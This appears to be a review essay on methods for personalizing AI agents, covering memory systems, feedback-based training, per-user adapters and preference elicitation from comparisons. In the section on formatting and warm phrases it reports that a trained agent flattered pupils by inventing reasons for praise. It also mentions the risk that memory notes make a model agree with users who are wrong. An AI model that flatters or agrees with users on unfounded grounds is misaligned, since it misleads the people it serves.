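Cognee has an add-on that rewrites skills, which Kovac (2026) describes in *Building Self-Improving Skills for Agents*. The add-on records what happened each time an agent used a skill, including any feedback from the user. When failures accumulate, it looks for a pattern and proposes a change to the skill's instructions. It then checks whether the new version does better and, if not, restores the old one. Kovac works for Cognee and reports no measurements of how much this helps.

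A developer has to set up this process separately from ordinary memory. Cognee's documentation page *self improving skills* gives an example in which a skill for assessing comments on code looks only at politeness. The developer loads the skills, has an agent try them and records a score for the faulty one. The low score triggers a proposed rewrite, which takes effect once the developer's program applies it. The example script gives the agent a description of the fault beforehand, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't test whether the agent can find faults by itself.

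If the researchers used Cognee's ordinary memory, they compared training with two memory systems, and "skill evolution" is the wrong name. The name would fit if they had turned the users' reactions into scores and applied the resulting proposals. Even then, the result would apply only to Cognee's version of skill evolution and would be weak evidence about other systems, such as TellOnce.

### Formatting, length and warm phrases

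In one example, the agent's homework answer had bold figures and a separate line for the result before training. After training, the agent wrote the same calculation as a plain paragraph. In another example, "Correct. Well done!" became four sentences that praised the pupil's approach and repeated the steps.

These changes are to the surface of the text, and not all of them are improvements. One comment from the trained agent told a pupil that converting three weeks to 21 days was "a key step many students miss", though the agent had no evidence of what many students miss. The same comment praised the pupil for not dividing by four, a step the problem didn't require. The simulated teacher wanted warmth, and the agent seems to have learned to supply it by inventing reasons for praise.

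Each of the three preferences fits in one line of a note, and the simulated users almost state that line themselves, with corrections such as "be more specific". It is therefore odd that the memory systems took about 15 sessions. In MultiSessionCollab, which used a different criterion, most of the improvement came within five sessions. The information was surely available to Mem0 and Cognee early on, so the problem must lie in storing, retrieving or following it.

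The small model probably makes memory look slower here than it would be with the large models that most people use. MultiSessionCollab's notes hardly helped Qwen-2.5-7B, which is almost twice the size of the model used here, until the researchers trained it to write better ones. A stronger model would probably become friendlier as soon as it read "this teacher wants friendly comments". Memory would then need far fewer sessions, while training would still have to wait for its first 16 samples.

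The test also didn't cover any preference like the one about backups. The students and teachers told the agent in each session not to overwrite the homework file, and the researchers didn't test whether it remembered that instruction.

### What the hints contributed

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, measured something different. It had only the student and the teacher, and it compared OpenClaw-RL's training methods with each other, not with memory. The model that played the users also rated the agent's first answer to each problem. These are the average ratings for the student's first 36 problems, starting from 0.17 without training:

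| Signal used for training | After 8 updates | After 16 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Hints only | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Scores alone achieved very little. A −1 shows that something was wrong with an answer, but the model would have to try many alternatives to discover that the problem was the bold type. Hints were far more effective, though their benefit appeared late. Wang and colleagues attribute the delay to the small number of responses with hints, but that explanation is incomplete. In their pseudocode, the hint-only method discards responses without hints, so a shortage of hints should postpone the updates rather than make the first eight less effective.

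Combining the two signals gained 0.59 in eight updates, while each signal alone gained only 0.08. Two signals can reinforce each other, but repeated runs are needed to confirm such a large effect. At 16 samples per update, eight updates use 128 agent responses, or about ten sessions of 13 interactions.

The first version reported clearly visible improvement after "36 problem-solving interactions" for the student and 24 grading interactions for the teacher. Each interaction covered a whole homework problem over several messages, so it counts as a session here. The revised version used a different test, so its figure of 10.3 doesn't mean that the method became three times as fast.

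The method also changed between the versions. The original system chose the longest hint, on the principle that a longer hint carries more information, and scored only the tokens the agent had written. Choosing hints by overlap, scoring several candidate tokens and clipping the log ratios all came later, so the March results are evidence for combining scores with hints, but not for these refinements.

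One test in the revised version varied the size of the judge. The agent needed 12.5 sessions on average with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 12.3 with an 8-billion-parameter judge, which would suggest that a small judge is good enough if the figures are correct. But the figures for the smaller judge are identical, user by user, to those the paper gives in another table for a 32-billion-parameter model. One of the two sets may be a copying error. Both averages are also higher than the 10.3 sessions in the main comparison, so the settings must have differed in some other way.

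OpenClaw-RL can also train agents on tasks without a user, where programs check the final result. Adding the judge's scores for individual steps raised performance from 0.17 to 0.30 on mathematics problems that the agent solved with tools. Performance rose only from 0.31 to 0.33 on tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, and the researchers evaluated that agent on tasks it had trained on. These results show that scores for individual steps can help, but they don't concern users' preferences.

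### Eight GPUs or a few hundred tokens

The personal-agent system used eight GPUs, split into groups of four, two, one and one for its different processes. Because of this split, users don't have to wait for training, but eight GPUs is a lot of hardware for a small model and three simulated users. A single person could not reasonably run it at home. An operator could spread the cost over many users, but in these tests the method outperformed memory only when the users also shared the weights.

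Memory needs no such hardware, but the user pays for its tokens with every request. At the price of Claude Fable 5.1, reading the 216 tokens of notes from MultiSessionCollab costs about 0.2 cents. The 1,800 tokens that Mem0 used per question would cost 1.8 cents, or $18 for a thousand questions. A small model would be much cheaper. With only a few users, fine-tuning is unlikely to save enough on context to pay for the GPUs, though the savings grow with the number of requests.

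Training would make more sense if a weak model kept ignoring a preference even when it was in the notes. But the training settings can also affect the model's other abilities. In the March tests, Wang and colleagues set the learning rate ten times higher for the personal agents than for the others and switched off the penalty that normally keeps a model close to its original version. Both choices help the agent adapt quickly but increase the risk that it gets worse at other tasks.

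### When users want opposite things

The three users never wanted opposite things from the same request. The student asked for an explanation, the teaching assistant for grading comments, and the teacher for remarks on strengths and weaknesses. Their homework files were also in different folders. The shared model could therefore tell from the request which style to use. The preferences that Kleine Buening and colleagues trained one after another were compatible too.

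Suppose instead that two students send the same request, and one wants bullet points while the other doesn't. If nothing in the context identifies the student, the model has to use bullet points with the same probability p for both. It satisfies one student with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, so their average satisfaction is 50% however long the training goes on.

The model is likely to adopt the more active student's preferences, even if nobody intends this. If three quarters of the feedback favours bullet points, the updates will mostly push the model that way, and the other student will have to keep correcting it. Each correction changes the weights a little, but the first student's next complaints change them back.

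*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of authors whose feedback changes the AI they write with. All the personalized models converge on the same style if the updates contain nothing specific to each author, but even a small author-specific part in each update can keep them different permanently.

Notes can supply this specific part. If one student's context says "this student wants bullet points" and another's says "no bullet points", the model receives different inputs, so one set of weights can satisfy both students. A shared model could therefore learn common habits, such as how to save homework files, while notes hold whatever differs from person to person. The OpenClaw-RL paper compares training and memory as alternatives, so it doesn't show how well they would work together.

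Wang and colleagues name adversarial feedback and privacy among the limitations of their system. As with SDPO, one hostile user could spoil a shared model for everyone. The model might also learn private details from one person's conversations and reveal them to another. Separate weights for each user would largely prevent both problems, but with them OpenClaw-RL lost its lead over memory in this experiment.

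## A separate set of trained weights for each user

OpenClaw-RL no longer outperformed memory when each user had a separate model. Several methods from the second half of 2026 keep something separate for each user but first train on data from many other people, so there is less to learn about a new user.

The usual choice is a private adapter for each user. The current form of this idea dates to OPPU (One PEFT Per User, 2024), which fine-tunes a separate LoRA adapter on each user's history, according to *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026).

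The studies of these methods all use recorded histories, mostly reviews, headlines, ratings and film tags, and test whether the model can reproduce what the same person produced next. None of them collects live feedback from users on the personalized model. An adapter trained this way learns to write or choose like the user, which isn't quite what an agent needs, because someone who writes long emails may still want short answers.

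### How WASP builds an adapter from finished texts

WASP replaces fine-tuning with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, processes a chunk of up to eight of the user's newest query-answer pairs, and the hypernetwork uses the result to produce an adapter in a single pass.

Between chunks, the program keeps a user state of fixed size, made up of vectors that each correspond to one column or row of the adapter. WASP adapts two weight tables in each of the model's 28 layers, and each table needs a B with eight columns and an A with eight rows, so the state has 28 × 2 × 16 = 896 vectors. For each vector, the program searches the new chunk for evidence relevant to that column or row, and it exchanges information between the vector and its counterparts in other layers. A last step expands each vector into the numbers of its column or row.

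Before reading a new chunk, the program mixes the old state with a default one:

starting state = (1 − Λ) × default state + Λ × previous state

Λ is a set of learned weights. The vector keeps most of what earlier chunks contributed where Λ is close to 1, and almost none of it where Λ is close to 0. The program never rereads the old texts, so the hundredth update takes no more computation than the second. With a history of 20,000 tokens, retraining an OPPU adapter takes over 100 times as much computation as one of these updates.

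Xie and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on reviews by 54,848 Amazon customers and abstracts by 22,421 researchers. For each person, it built an adapter from the earlier chunks, and the training made the person's next texts more probable:

loss = E_with + 0.3 × softplus(E_with − E_without)

E_with and E_without are the prediction errors with and without the adapter. Softplus is a smooth curve that stays near zero for negative numbers and rises for positive ones, so the second term adds a penalty when the adapter makes predictions worse.

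The answers in WASP's training data are always the user's own text, but the answers in an agent's logs are written by the agent. If trained on those logs, WASP, like PAMU, could learn the agent's habits instead of the user's preferences. It would need to train on the versions that the user finally sent.

### WASP against retrieval and earlier adapters

Xie and colleagues first tested a version that reads a whole history at once, using the public benchmark LaMP and a companion benchmark with longer texts. They then tested the running version on 200 reviewers and 200 researchers, with each person's texts in date order. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the model's text shares with what the person wrote, here on a scale of 0 to 100. SHINE and P2P also use hypernetworks, but they build each adapter from a compressed snapshot of the history.

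| Method | Classification accuracy, whole history | Reviews, ROUGE-1 | Abstracts, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 55.7% | 27.9 | 39.9 |
| Two retrieved records | 52.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Full history in context | 62.5% | 28.7 | 40.3 |
| OPPU | 64.8% | 32.6 | 39.2 |
| P2P | 62.6% | 31.0 | 39.8 |
| SHINE | 66.3% | 33.5 | 39.4 |
| WASP | 74.2% | 33.6 | 40.5 |

On reviews, trained weights helped far more than putting the history in the context. On abstracts, no form of personalization made much difference, and OPPU's adapters made the model slightly worse. The running update added little, since WASP scored 32.9 on reviews and 40.1 on abstracts without it.

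The researchers tested the whole-history version with histories of different lengths from 200 users. WASP had the best average score at every length. Its lead was clearest beyond about 1,000 tokens, or two to three Amazon reviews, where the other methods levelled off or got worse. In the dated streams, quality stayed stable as the history grew, and the benefit of the running update generally increased.

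The comparison with retrieval is weak. The retrieval system supplied only two past records and did worse than no personalization, perhaps because the researchers had trained the base model for these tasks without any history in its prompt.

WASP's lead on LaMP may also be inflated. The film-tagging task contributed most to that lead, with WASP scoring 66.8% and the next best method 53.7%. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Heirloom* that many LaMP entries overlap so much that they probably belong to the same person. After merging these entries, they counted only 50 people in the film-tagging task, where Xie and colleagues count 918 users. Some test users were therefore probably also in the training data, which would favour methods that train on many users. Without film tagging, WASP's lead in classification falls from 7.9 points to about 5.

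WASP handled changed preferences almost perfectly in an artificial test. Constructed users liked or disliked each of four film genres, and a second chunk of their history reversed some of these tastes. WASP was right about all the reversed tastes and about 99.7% of those that didn't appear in the second chunk. But the researchers had trained it on 96,000 histories of this kind, in which every rating directly shows the user's taste.

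The WASP paper presents the method as suitable for phones, but the base model and hypernetwork together used 17.3 GiB of memory in the paper's tests, more than most phones have.

### How much of a private adapter is private?

In *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) compared the OPPU adapters of 49 to 101 users on each of four LaMP tasks. They identified the 32 directions, out of 4,096, in which one group's adapters changed the model's internal signals most. They then measured what share of another user's adapter, by the squared size of its changes, lay along those directions. Thirty-two random directions would cover 0.8%.

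As a control, they dealt the same training examples out at random to invented users and trained adapters for those too:

| Task | Covered by directions from real users | Covered by directions from random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Film tags | 54.1% | 37.7% |
| News categories | 62.1% | 41.1% |
| Paper titles | 67.9% | 53.6% |
| Tweets | 62.0% | 46.2% |

A random group of examples doesn't reflect any one person's tastes, so two thirds to four fifths of the overlap probably comes from the task. An adapter learns something about tagging films no matter whose tags it is trained on. The other 14 to 21 points seem to reflect habits that real people share.

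These figures don't measure what percentage of an adapter is personal. Two users can share a direction but need opposite amounts of it, for example if it lengthens texts for one and shortens them for the other. Some of what lies outside the shared directions may also be noise.

Sui and colleagues propose an alternative, LINEUP, which fits far fewer numbers to each user. It first trains a bank of 32 small adapters on many users. For a new user, the program selects between 4 and 16 of them based on the user's history, with the number depending on the task, and mixes four of these based on the current request. It then corrects the mixture's errors by fitting eight numbers to the user in ten training steps, whereas an OPPU adapter in the same tests has 4.19 million numbers.

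LINEUP had the best average score on all 12 measures across six LaMP tasks. The researchers also limited how many past records each method could use:

| Past records | News accuracy: retrieval | News accuracy: OPPU | News accuracy: LINEUP | Headlines, ROUGE-1: OPPU | Headlines, ROUGE-1: LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 79.3% | 80.6% | 21.5 | 21.9 |
| 8 | 77.0% | 79.3% | 80.7% | 21.5 | 22.2 |
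| 32 | 78.8% | 79.3% | 81.3% | 21.5 | 22.2 |
| All (220 or 270 on average) | 81.7% | 80.1% | 82.2% | 21.6 | 22.2 |

Without personalization, the model scored 78.3% on news and 18.6 on headlines. OPPU therefore gained 2.9 points on headlines from one past article and only 0.1 more from all the others. A single headline shows very little about a journalist's style, so most of what the "private" adapter learned can't have been about its user. This is stronger evidence against private adapters than the shared directions are.

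Removing LINEUP's eight numbers also made little difference, lowering accuracy on film tags only from 64.5% to 63.4%. Accuracy fell to 49.7% when the program chose parts from the shared bank at random instead of using the user's history. Most of the personalization therefore comes from choosing the right shared parts, although the film-tagging figures are subject to the same doubt about duplicate people as WASP's.

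A shared bank probably works worst for unusual preferences, such as naming a backup folder "Old", because eight numbers can't encode them. A private adapter could learn such a preference from enough examples, but a one-line note could record it immediately.

### Sixteen numbers from one interaction

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, go further and fit nothing to the new user by training. Their method, LatentPersonal, gives everyone the same adapter and inserts 16 numbers between its two halves:

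change in W = B × diag(z) × A

Each number in z strengthens, weakens or reverses one of the adapter's 16 components. A small network estimates z from the user's interactions in 0.02 to 0.07 seconds. During training, the network sees some of a person's interactions and learns to choose a z that helps the model predict that person's other interactions. A penalty keeps z close to a standard normal distribution unless the evidence justifies moving it, so that z doesn't simply encode the topic of one conversation.

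The researchers used recorded data from four benchmarks, with separate users for training and testing. GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer from 1 to 10 on how well its content suited the user. The table shows two of the benchmarks, HiCUPID and PRISM. HiCUPID consists of conversations with a personal assistant. For PRISM, real people talked to various models and rated them.

| Interactions seen | HiCUPID: LatentPersonal | HiCUPID: examples in prompt | PRISM: LatentPersonal | PRISM: examples in prompt |
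|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.95 | 3.85 | 4.28 | 4.11 |
| 2 | 5.92 | 4.25 | 4.82 | 4.71 |
| 4 | 5.94 | 4.64 | 5.30 | 4.82 |
| 8 | 6.24 | 5.52 | 5.79 | 5.84 |

The untrained model scored 3.57 on HiCUPID and 4.18 on PRISM. On HiCUPID, nearly all of LatentPersonal's improvement came from the first interaction. Much of that improvement may come from training on the benchmark's other users, which teaches the model what a good answer looks like on that benchmark. On PRISM, one interaction added only 0.1 points and eight added 1.6, about as much as putting eight examples in the prompt did. The evidence that one interaction is enough for real people is therefore weak.

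Chen and colleagues also report that performance drops sharply when they set all 16 numbers to zero. Multiplying by zero switches off the whole adapter, including everything it learned about the task, so the drop doesn't prove personalization. Giving users someone else's numbers is a better test, and those numbers worked less well than the users' own.

### Thirty-five terabytes

An adapter for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, has 17.4 million parameters in the Heirloom study. At two bytes each, that makes 35 MB per user, or 35 TB for a million users. The other methods need less:

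| Method | Stored for each user | For a million users |
|---|---|---|
| Heirloom's adapter | 35 MB | 35 TB |
| WASP | 8.7 MB | 8.7 TB |
| OPPU, as tested by Sui and colleagues | 8.4 MB | 8.4 TB |
| TAP-PER | 66 KB | 66 GB |
| LatentPersonal | 32 bytes | 32 MB |
| LINEUP | 16 bytes | 16 MB |

The table leaves out what all users share, such as LINEUP's 151 MB bank. LINEUP also has to keep each user's history, or a summary of it, to choose from the bank.

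A large company can easily store 35 TB, which fits on a few big hard drives. Speed is probably the bigger difficulty, because the server has to load the right adapter whenever a user sends a request. A GPU with 80 GB of memory has room for fewer than 2,300 adapters of this size, even without the model loaded.

*Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TAP-PER, which stores eight learned vectors per user and places them in front of each request. The model processes these vectors like words, though people can't read them. TAP-PER also stores a vector for every past record. With 100 records, these take up 0.8 MB, about 12 times as much as the eight learned vectors.

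Cao and colleagues simulated a stream of feedback by training on the first half of each user's recorded history, then adding the second half in five batches. Updating only the user's vectors steadily improved results on paper titles but helped less with film tags, where each batch held few examples. Updating the shared parts as well scored within about a point of retraining everything from scratch. The researchers call this test a controlled probe rather than a full simulation of real use, where feedback can be late, biased or hostile.

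### When the base model changes

A new base model may not have the tables of weights that an old adapter changes. For example, Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, while Qwen3.5-2B has 24, three quarters of which use a different kind of attention. The vocabulary also grew from about 152,000 to 248,000 tokens, and the tokens are numbered differently. Such upgrades are frequent. Apple changed the language model on its devices at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026.

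An adapter can lose accuracy when its base model is updated, even if their shapes still match. When Qwen3-4B was trained further without any change in its architecture, the old adapters still loaded, but accuracy fell by 7.2 points and 23% of previously correct answers became wrong. The adapters had learned corrections to signals that the new weights no longer produced.

Heirloom therefore carries over the old model's behaviour instead of its weights. The old model, with the user's adapter, reads stored inputs such as film descriptions and gives each of 15 tags a probability. The phone saves these probabilities, unloads the old model and trains a new adapter to match them, by the same kind of distillation that SDPO uses. It doesn't need the tags the user originally chose. Chen and colleagues tested this on the LaMP histories of 19 people with 92 to 251 films each:

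| Film tags correct | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 54.3% | 58.9% | 57.0% |
| New model, no personal adapter | 38.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| Heirloom, stored inputs | 56.2% | 59.5% | 56.7% |
| Heirloom, other people's inputs | 53.8% | 58.0% | 55.1% |
| Retraining with the user's tags | 56.7% | 61.2% | 57.2% |

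Heirloom preserved nearly all of the old accuracy and did almost as well as retraining. It did slightly worse on product ratings, where accuracy fell from 73.8% to 72.9% with 128 of each user's 450 stored reviews, but rose to 74.5% with all 450. For headlines, retraining on the user's own examples was still clearly better.

The method works so well partly because the old model was trained on the same films and still predicts most of the tags the user gave those films. Deleting the tags therefore protects privacy less than one might expect, because anyone with the old model, the adapter and the film descriptions could recover many of the tags.

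On a OnePlus 15 phone, moving a typical user's adapter to Qwen3.5-4B took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery, while retraining took 10 minutes and used 5%. Chen and colleagues tested only single upgrades, so small losses might add up over several upgrades.

A memory note such as "no bullet points" needs no such transfer, because it works with the new model as soon as the program loads the note. Film tags are harder to put into a line of text, and adding eight of the user's tagged films to the prompt left the new models 6 to 15 points below the old accuracy. These models were small, however, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier LaMP results in which retrieval with larger models could outperform per-user fine-tuning.

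## Learning preferences from a few direct comparisons

Methods that train separate weights for each user need examples of what that person has written or chosen, which a new user may not have. An agent can instead show the user pairs of answers at the start and ask which one they prefer, whereas PAHF asks in the middle of a task. Some methods reportedly work well after five to ten such choices. Whether so few are enough depends on how much each choice reveals and on what the agent had already learned about people.

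### From ten answers to thirty-six

Ten error-free answers can single out one of 1,024 equally likely profiles, provided that every yes/no question splits the remaining profiles in half.

People misread questions and change their minds, however. If each answer is wrong with probability e, it carries less than one bit of information:

information per answer = 1 + e × log₂ e + (1 − e) × log₂ (1 − e)

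With e = 0.2, each answer gives 1 − 0.46 − 0.26 = 0.28 bits. The program still needs ten bits, or roughly 10/0.28 ≈ 36 answers. If it stopped after ten answers, the chance that all ten were right would be 11%.

The program can manage with 36 answers only if it chooses its questions very cleverly. If it asked each of the ten questions five times and went with the majority answer, it would collect 50 answers and find the right profile only 55% of the time.

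Real questions also rarely divide users evenly. If nine users in ten would give the same answer, even an error-free answer gives only 0.47 bits on average. If one user in a thousand wants backups in a folder called "Old", asking about it gives about 0.01 bits. A program that looks for the most informative question would ask almost anything else first, so the user has to mention such a preference unprompted. The same is true of any preference that none of the profiles includes.

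Preferences also depend on the task. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants rigorous derivations in mathematics but intuitive explanations in biology. If a user had an unrelated profile for each of four kinds of task, the program would need 40 bits, or about 144 answers with the same error rate. Most people's tastes in different areas overlap, so the number should be lower, but one short questionnaire is unlikely to cover everything an agent does.

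### Two questions about dinner

In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) introduce UserAlign. The method avoids much of this difficulty because it only tries to find the best of 20 ready-made responses to one question, rather than identify the user's whole profile.

The simplest version describes each dinner suggestion with two numbers, one for how spicy it is and one for how plant-based it is. A profile is a pair of weights, θ, for these two features. If φ(y) stands for the two numbers of a response y, the model of the user is:

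probability of preferring y to y′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ · (φ(y) − φ(y′))))

Pădurean and colleagues give an example with a simulated user who avoids both heat and meat. Here are four of the dishes from that example, with made-up scores:

| Dish | Spiciness | Plant-based |
|---|---|---|
| Ribeye steak | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Chicken fajitas with jalapeño | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| Thai green curry | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Vegetable risotto | −0.8 | 0.9 |

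UserAlign compares the dish that currently looks best with the dish that could beat it by the widest margin under any remaining profile. Suppose the steak looks best at first. UserAlign compares it with the curry, which differs from it most. The user slightly prefers the curry, so UserAlign discards every profile that favours the steak. The curry now looks best, and UserAlign compares it with the risotto. The user prefers the risotto, which rules out every profile that favours the curry.

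About a seventh of the possible directions for θ remain, and the risotto is the best dish for all of them, so UserAlign stops there without determining how strongly the user dislikes heat compared with meat.

UserAlign needs so few questions because it treats every answer as error-free. The first comparison was nearly a tie for this user, and UserAlign would still have ended with the risotto if they had picked the steak. But if they had clicked on the curry by mistake in the second comparison, UserAlign could no longer have chosen the risotto.

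### How often users preferred the result

In the main tests, a pretrained embedding model converted each text to 64 numbers and each image to 512. GPT-4o-mini simulated the users from short persona descriptions. A win means the simulated user preferred UserAlign's choice to the default answer from the model that wrote the other responses.

| Task | No comparisons | One comparison | Stopped early | Run to the end |
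|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 54.0% | 74.7% | 100% after 11.4 | 98.7% after 19.1 |
| Travel | 58.7% | 74.0% | 94.7% after 11.6 | 100% after 20.7 |
| Images of game heroes | 40.7% | 58.0% | 86.0% after 34.1 | 94.7% after 49.3 |
| Questions from various fields | 51.7% | 65.3% | 84.8% after 5.0 | 96.3% after 21.1 |

The first comparison helped most, adding 14 to 21 points. When run to the end, UserAlign needed at least 19 comparisons to find the best of 20 responses. A plain knockout tournament does this in 19 without learning anything about the user. With 64 features and only 20 responses, almost any ranking fits some possible user profile, so the program can't rule out a response until that response loses a comparison. The two-feature dinner example makes the method look more efficient than it was in these tests.

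UserAlign's advantage over a tournament is clearer when there are many options. When Pădurean and colleagues gave it 1,000 food suggestions, its choice won 86.7% of the time after five comparisons and 96.7% after 20.

Another version, which allows for wrong answers, usually reached the limit of 199 comparisons, and its choices on food won only 84.7% of the time. Choosing 199 pairs at random did better (93.3%), so this version must have been choosing uninformative pairs, perhaps by repeating similar ones.

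In a study with 960 people recruited online, half acted out a persona and half followed their own taste. These are the results for the people who followed their own taste:

| Task and number of comparisons | Random response | Randomly chosen pairs | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, 5 | 43.8% | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| Food, 10 | 43.8% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Images, 10 | 42.3% | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| Images, 20 | 42.3% | 79.2% | 82.4% |

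Having users compare even random pairs helped far more than choosing the pairs carefully. On food, five random pairs raised the win rate by about 30 points, and choosing the pairs with UserAlign added another six. On images, the difference between random selection and UserAlign could easily be due to chance. The win rates may also be somewhat inflated, because many people had probably picked the winning response several times before they compared it with the default.

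UserAlign's main drawback for an agent that works with one person for months is that it treats every question separately, so it would start from scratch when the same user asks about tomorrow's dinner. Pădurean and colleagues suggest using past preferences as a next step but didn't test this. Ten comparisons are also unnecessary for a user who can type "mild and vegetarian". Comparisons are more useful for pictures, where many people know what they like only when they see it.

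### Synthetic users, named features and automatic scores

Three other methods do apply what they learn to new questions. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) first trains a model on many synthetic users. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) describes answers with a short list of named features. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents MPG-DPO, which uses automatic scores to decide which pairs to show.

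| Method | Choices per user | What it had beforehand | Result | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSPO | 9 | Over a million synthetic choices | Beat the untrained model 68.2% of the time | 50 people |
| FaST | 50 | 20 features from GPT-4o and a model to score them | Beat the untrained model 73.8% of the time | GPT-4o-mini |
| MPG-DPO | Probably thousands | Five scoring scales, a trained scorer and earlier comparisons | Win rate 0.6 to 1.6 points above ordinary online training | The model that played the user |

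FSPO puts a few of a user's choices into the prompt of Llama-3.2-3B and trains the model to predict that user's next choice. After training on many users, the model should be able to interpret a few choices from someone new. These also go into the prompt, and the weights don't change.

In tests with new synthetic users, FSPO's answers beat the untrained model's 65.7% of the time after seeing one of the user's choices, 72.1% after four and 82.6% after eight. Putting the choices in the untrained model's prompt gave a win rate of only 63.2%. A model trained on everyone's pooled preferences, with no information about the individual, reached 72.4%. FSPO with four choices therefore did no better than the pooled model, and personalization accounted for only about ten points of its best result.

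The study with people didn't include the model trained on pooled preferences, so some of the 68.2% may reflect answers that almost everyone likes better. The researchers also kept all answers in plain paragraphs of similar length, so the study couldn't show whether FSPO learns that someone dislikes bullet points or wants short answers.

The synthetic users were also more consistent than real people are likely to be. At first, a user might choose a vegan cake in one pair and a steakhouse in another because their description said nothing about food. GPT-4o added details to the descriptions until the choices agreed. The uncertainty in a user's choices, measured as entropy, fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. This is roughly equivalent to reducing wrong answers from 33% to 3%, and it raises the maximum information a single choice can give from about 0.08 to 0.81 bits.

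### Twenty weights for each user

In FaST, every user fills in the same questionnaire, picking one of four explanations for each question. GPT-4o reads the questionnaire and lists 20 features in which the answers differ, such as humour or technical jargon. A small model then scores each answer on each feature. Only the weights are personal:

reward = sum over the features of (user's weight × answer's score)

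The program finds the weights that make the user's choices most probable. It then trains a language model on the model's own highest-reward answers.

After 50 picks, FaST correctly predicted 75.3% of the users' picks on new questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. A reward model with all its weights trained on the same picks predicted 72.0% correctly. FaST was about as accurate with 16 picks as with 50, probably because it has only 20 numbers to learn.

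GPT-4o simulated all eight users, who differed in only three preferences: child-friendly or expert answers, short or detailed ones, and funny or impersonal ones. Three bits are enough to tell eight users apart, and one choice among four answers can provide two bits, so a program that knew the eight profiles could in principle have identified each user with two well-designed questions. Thonet and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may be richer.

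The list of features also limits what FaST can learn. None of the 20 features directly measures length, although half of the users wanted short answers. The closest, "precision", covers how precise and detailed an explanation is. Bullet points aren't on the list either, so FaST could learn that a user dislikes them only if they correlated with a feature it does score.

FaST's named features let it suggest new responses, whereas UserAlign can only choose from a fixed pool. In a second test with fantasy characters, a reckless warrior often had to choose the least bad of three sensible actions. FaST learned from those choices that the character preferred direct action. Its own suggestions beat the best option on offer 70.7% of the time.

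### Leaving out questions with known answers

MPG-DPO asks the user for fewer comparisons by skipping pairs whose outcome earlier choices already imply. A scoring model rates each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning. The differences between the chosen and rejected answers' scores show which trade-offs the user accepts.

Suppose a user picked the clearer of two equally correct answers, and later picked an answer that was two points more correct but one point less clear. The program can predict that they would also give up one point of clarity for three points of correctness, so it skips that comparison. It still needs to ask whether they would give up one point of clarity for one point of correctness. Zhang and colleagues call the set of accepted trade-offs a preference cone. They prove, under some assumptions, that the share of comparisons wasted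 on answers the cone already rules out shrinks towards zero.

The gains were small, and the method wasn't designed to learn from a handful of answers per person. Zhang and colleagues made three passes over a public collection of prompts, using a language model in place of the user to judge each pair. For the results in the table, three different models played the user, and each also judged the model it had helped to train. The results therefore cover at most three sets of preferences, none from human users. The model that played the user had also written the scoring instructions, so the five scales may suit it better than they would a person.

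### What other people's preferences are worth

UserAlign used no data about other users, but it started with a varied set of responses written by GPT-4o and an embedding model that could already identify similar ones. The other three methods relied on more preparation. It lets the methods learn from a few answers, but counts of the user's choices don't include it.

The amount of training data affected FSPO's win rate about as much as the number of choices the user made. With half of the training data for each synthetic user, the win rate after eight choices fell from 82.6% to 78.3%. With a tenth, it fell to 70.1%, about the same as the fully trained model's win rate after two choices.

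Bose and colleagues use other people's preferences more directly. Their method, CAPE, learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together. Users who want detailed explanations often like worked examples too, so the program can learn something about both from one answer.

Without such connections, a few questions would reveal little. Each test task had 15 possible preferences, and the simulated users cared about only two to four of them, so five random questions would find on average just one of a typical user's three preferences. With five questions, CAPE's answers reached 80.8% agreement with the users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for a model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. Most of the benefit came from the learned connections, while adapting each question to the previous answers saved only about one question.

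Language models already contain some knowledge of what users are likely to prefer. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses a model to guess a new user's trade-offs, such as how much they would pay to save time, and then corrects the guess as the user makes choices. Before the first choice, the guess predicted users' decisions 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than starting with no assumptions. It was about as useful as survey data from 6 to 40 other people, so it helps most when a service has only a few users.

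## Memory in commercial assistants and its effect on agreement

Per-user adapters and paired comparisons come from research papers. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the open-source agent OpenClaw adapt to their users with text, and their makers' guides to memory don't mention training separate weights for each person. Text is easier to correct than weights, but a model with notes on what a user believes is more likely to agree with that user when they are wrong.

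### What four assistants remember

The assistants' makers describe the main memory features in OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* and OpenClaw's *Memory overview*.

| Assistant | What it draws on | When memory changes | What the user can see and delete |
|---|---|---|---|
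| ChatGPT | A running summary, saved memories, past chats, files and connected apps | Continually | The summary, saved memories, chats and some of the sources behind a response |
| Claude | Short files, one per topic, and searches of past chats | During each chat | Every topic file |
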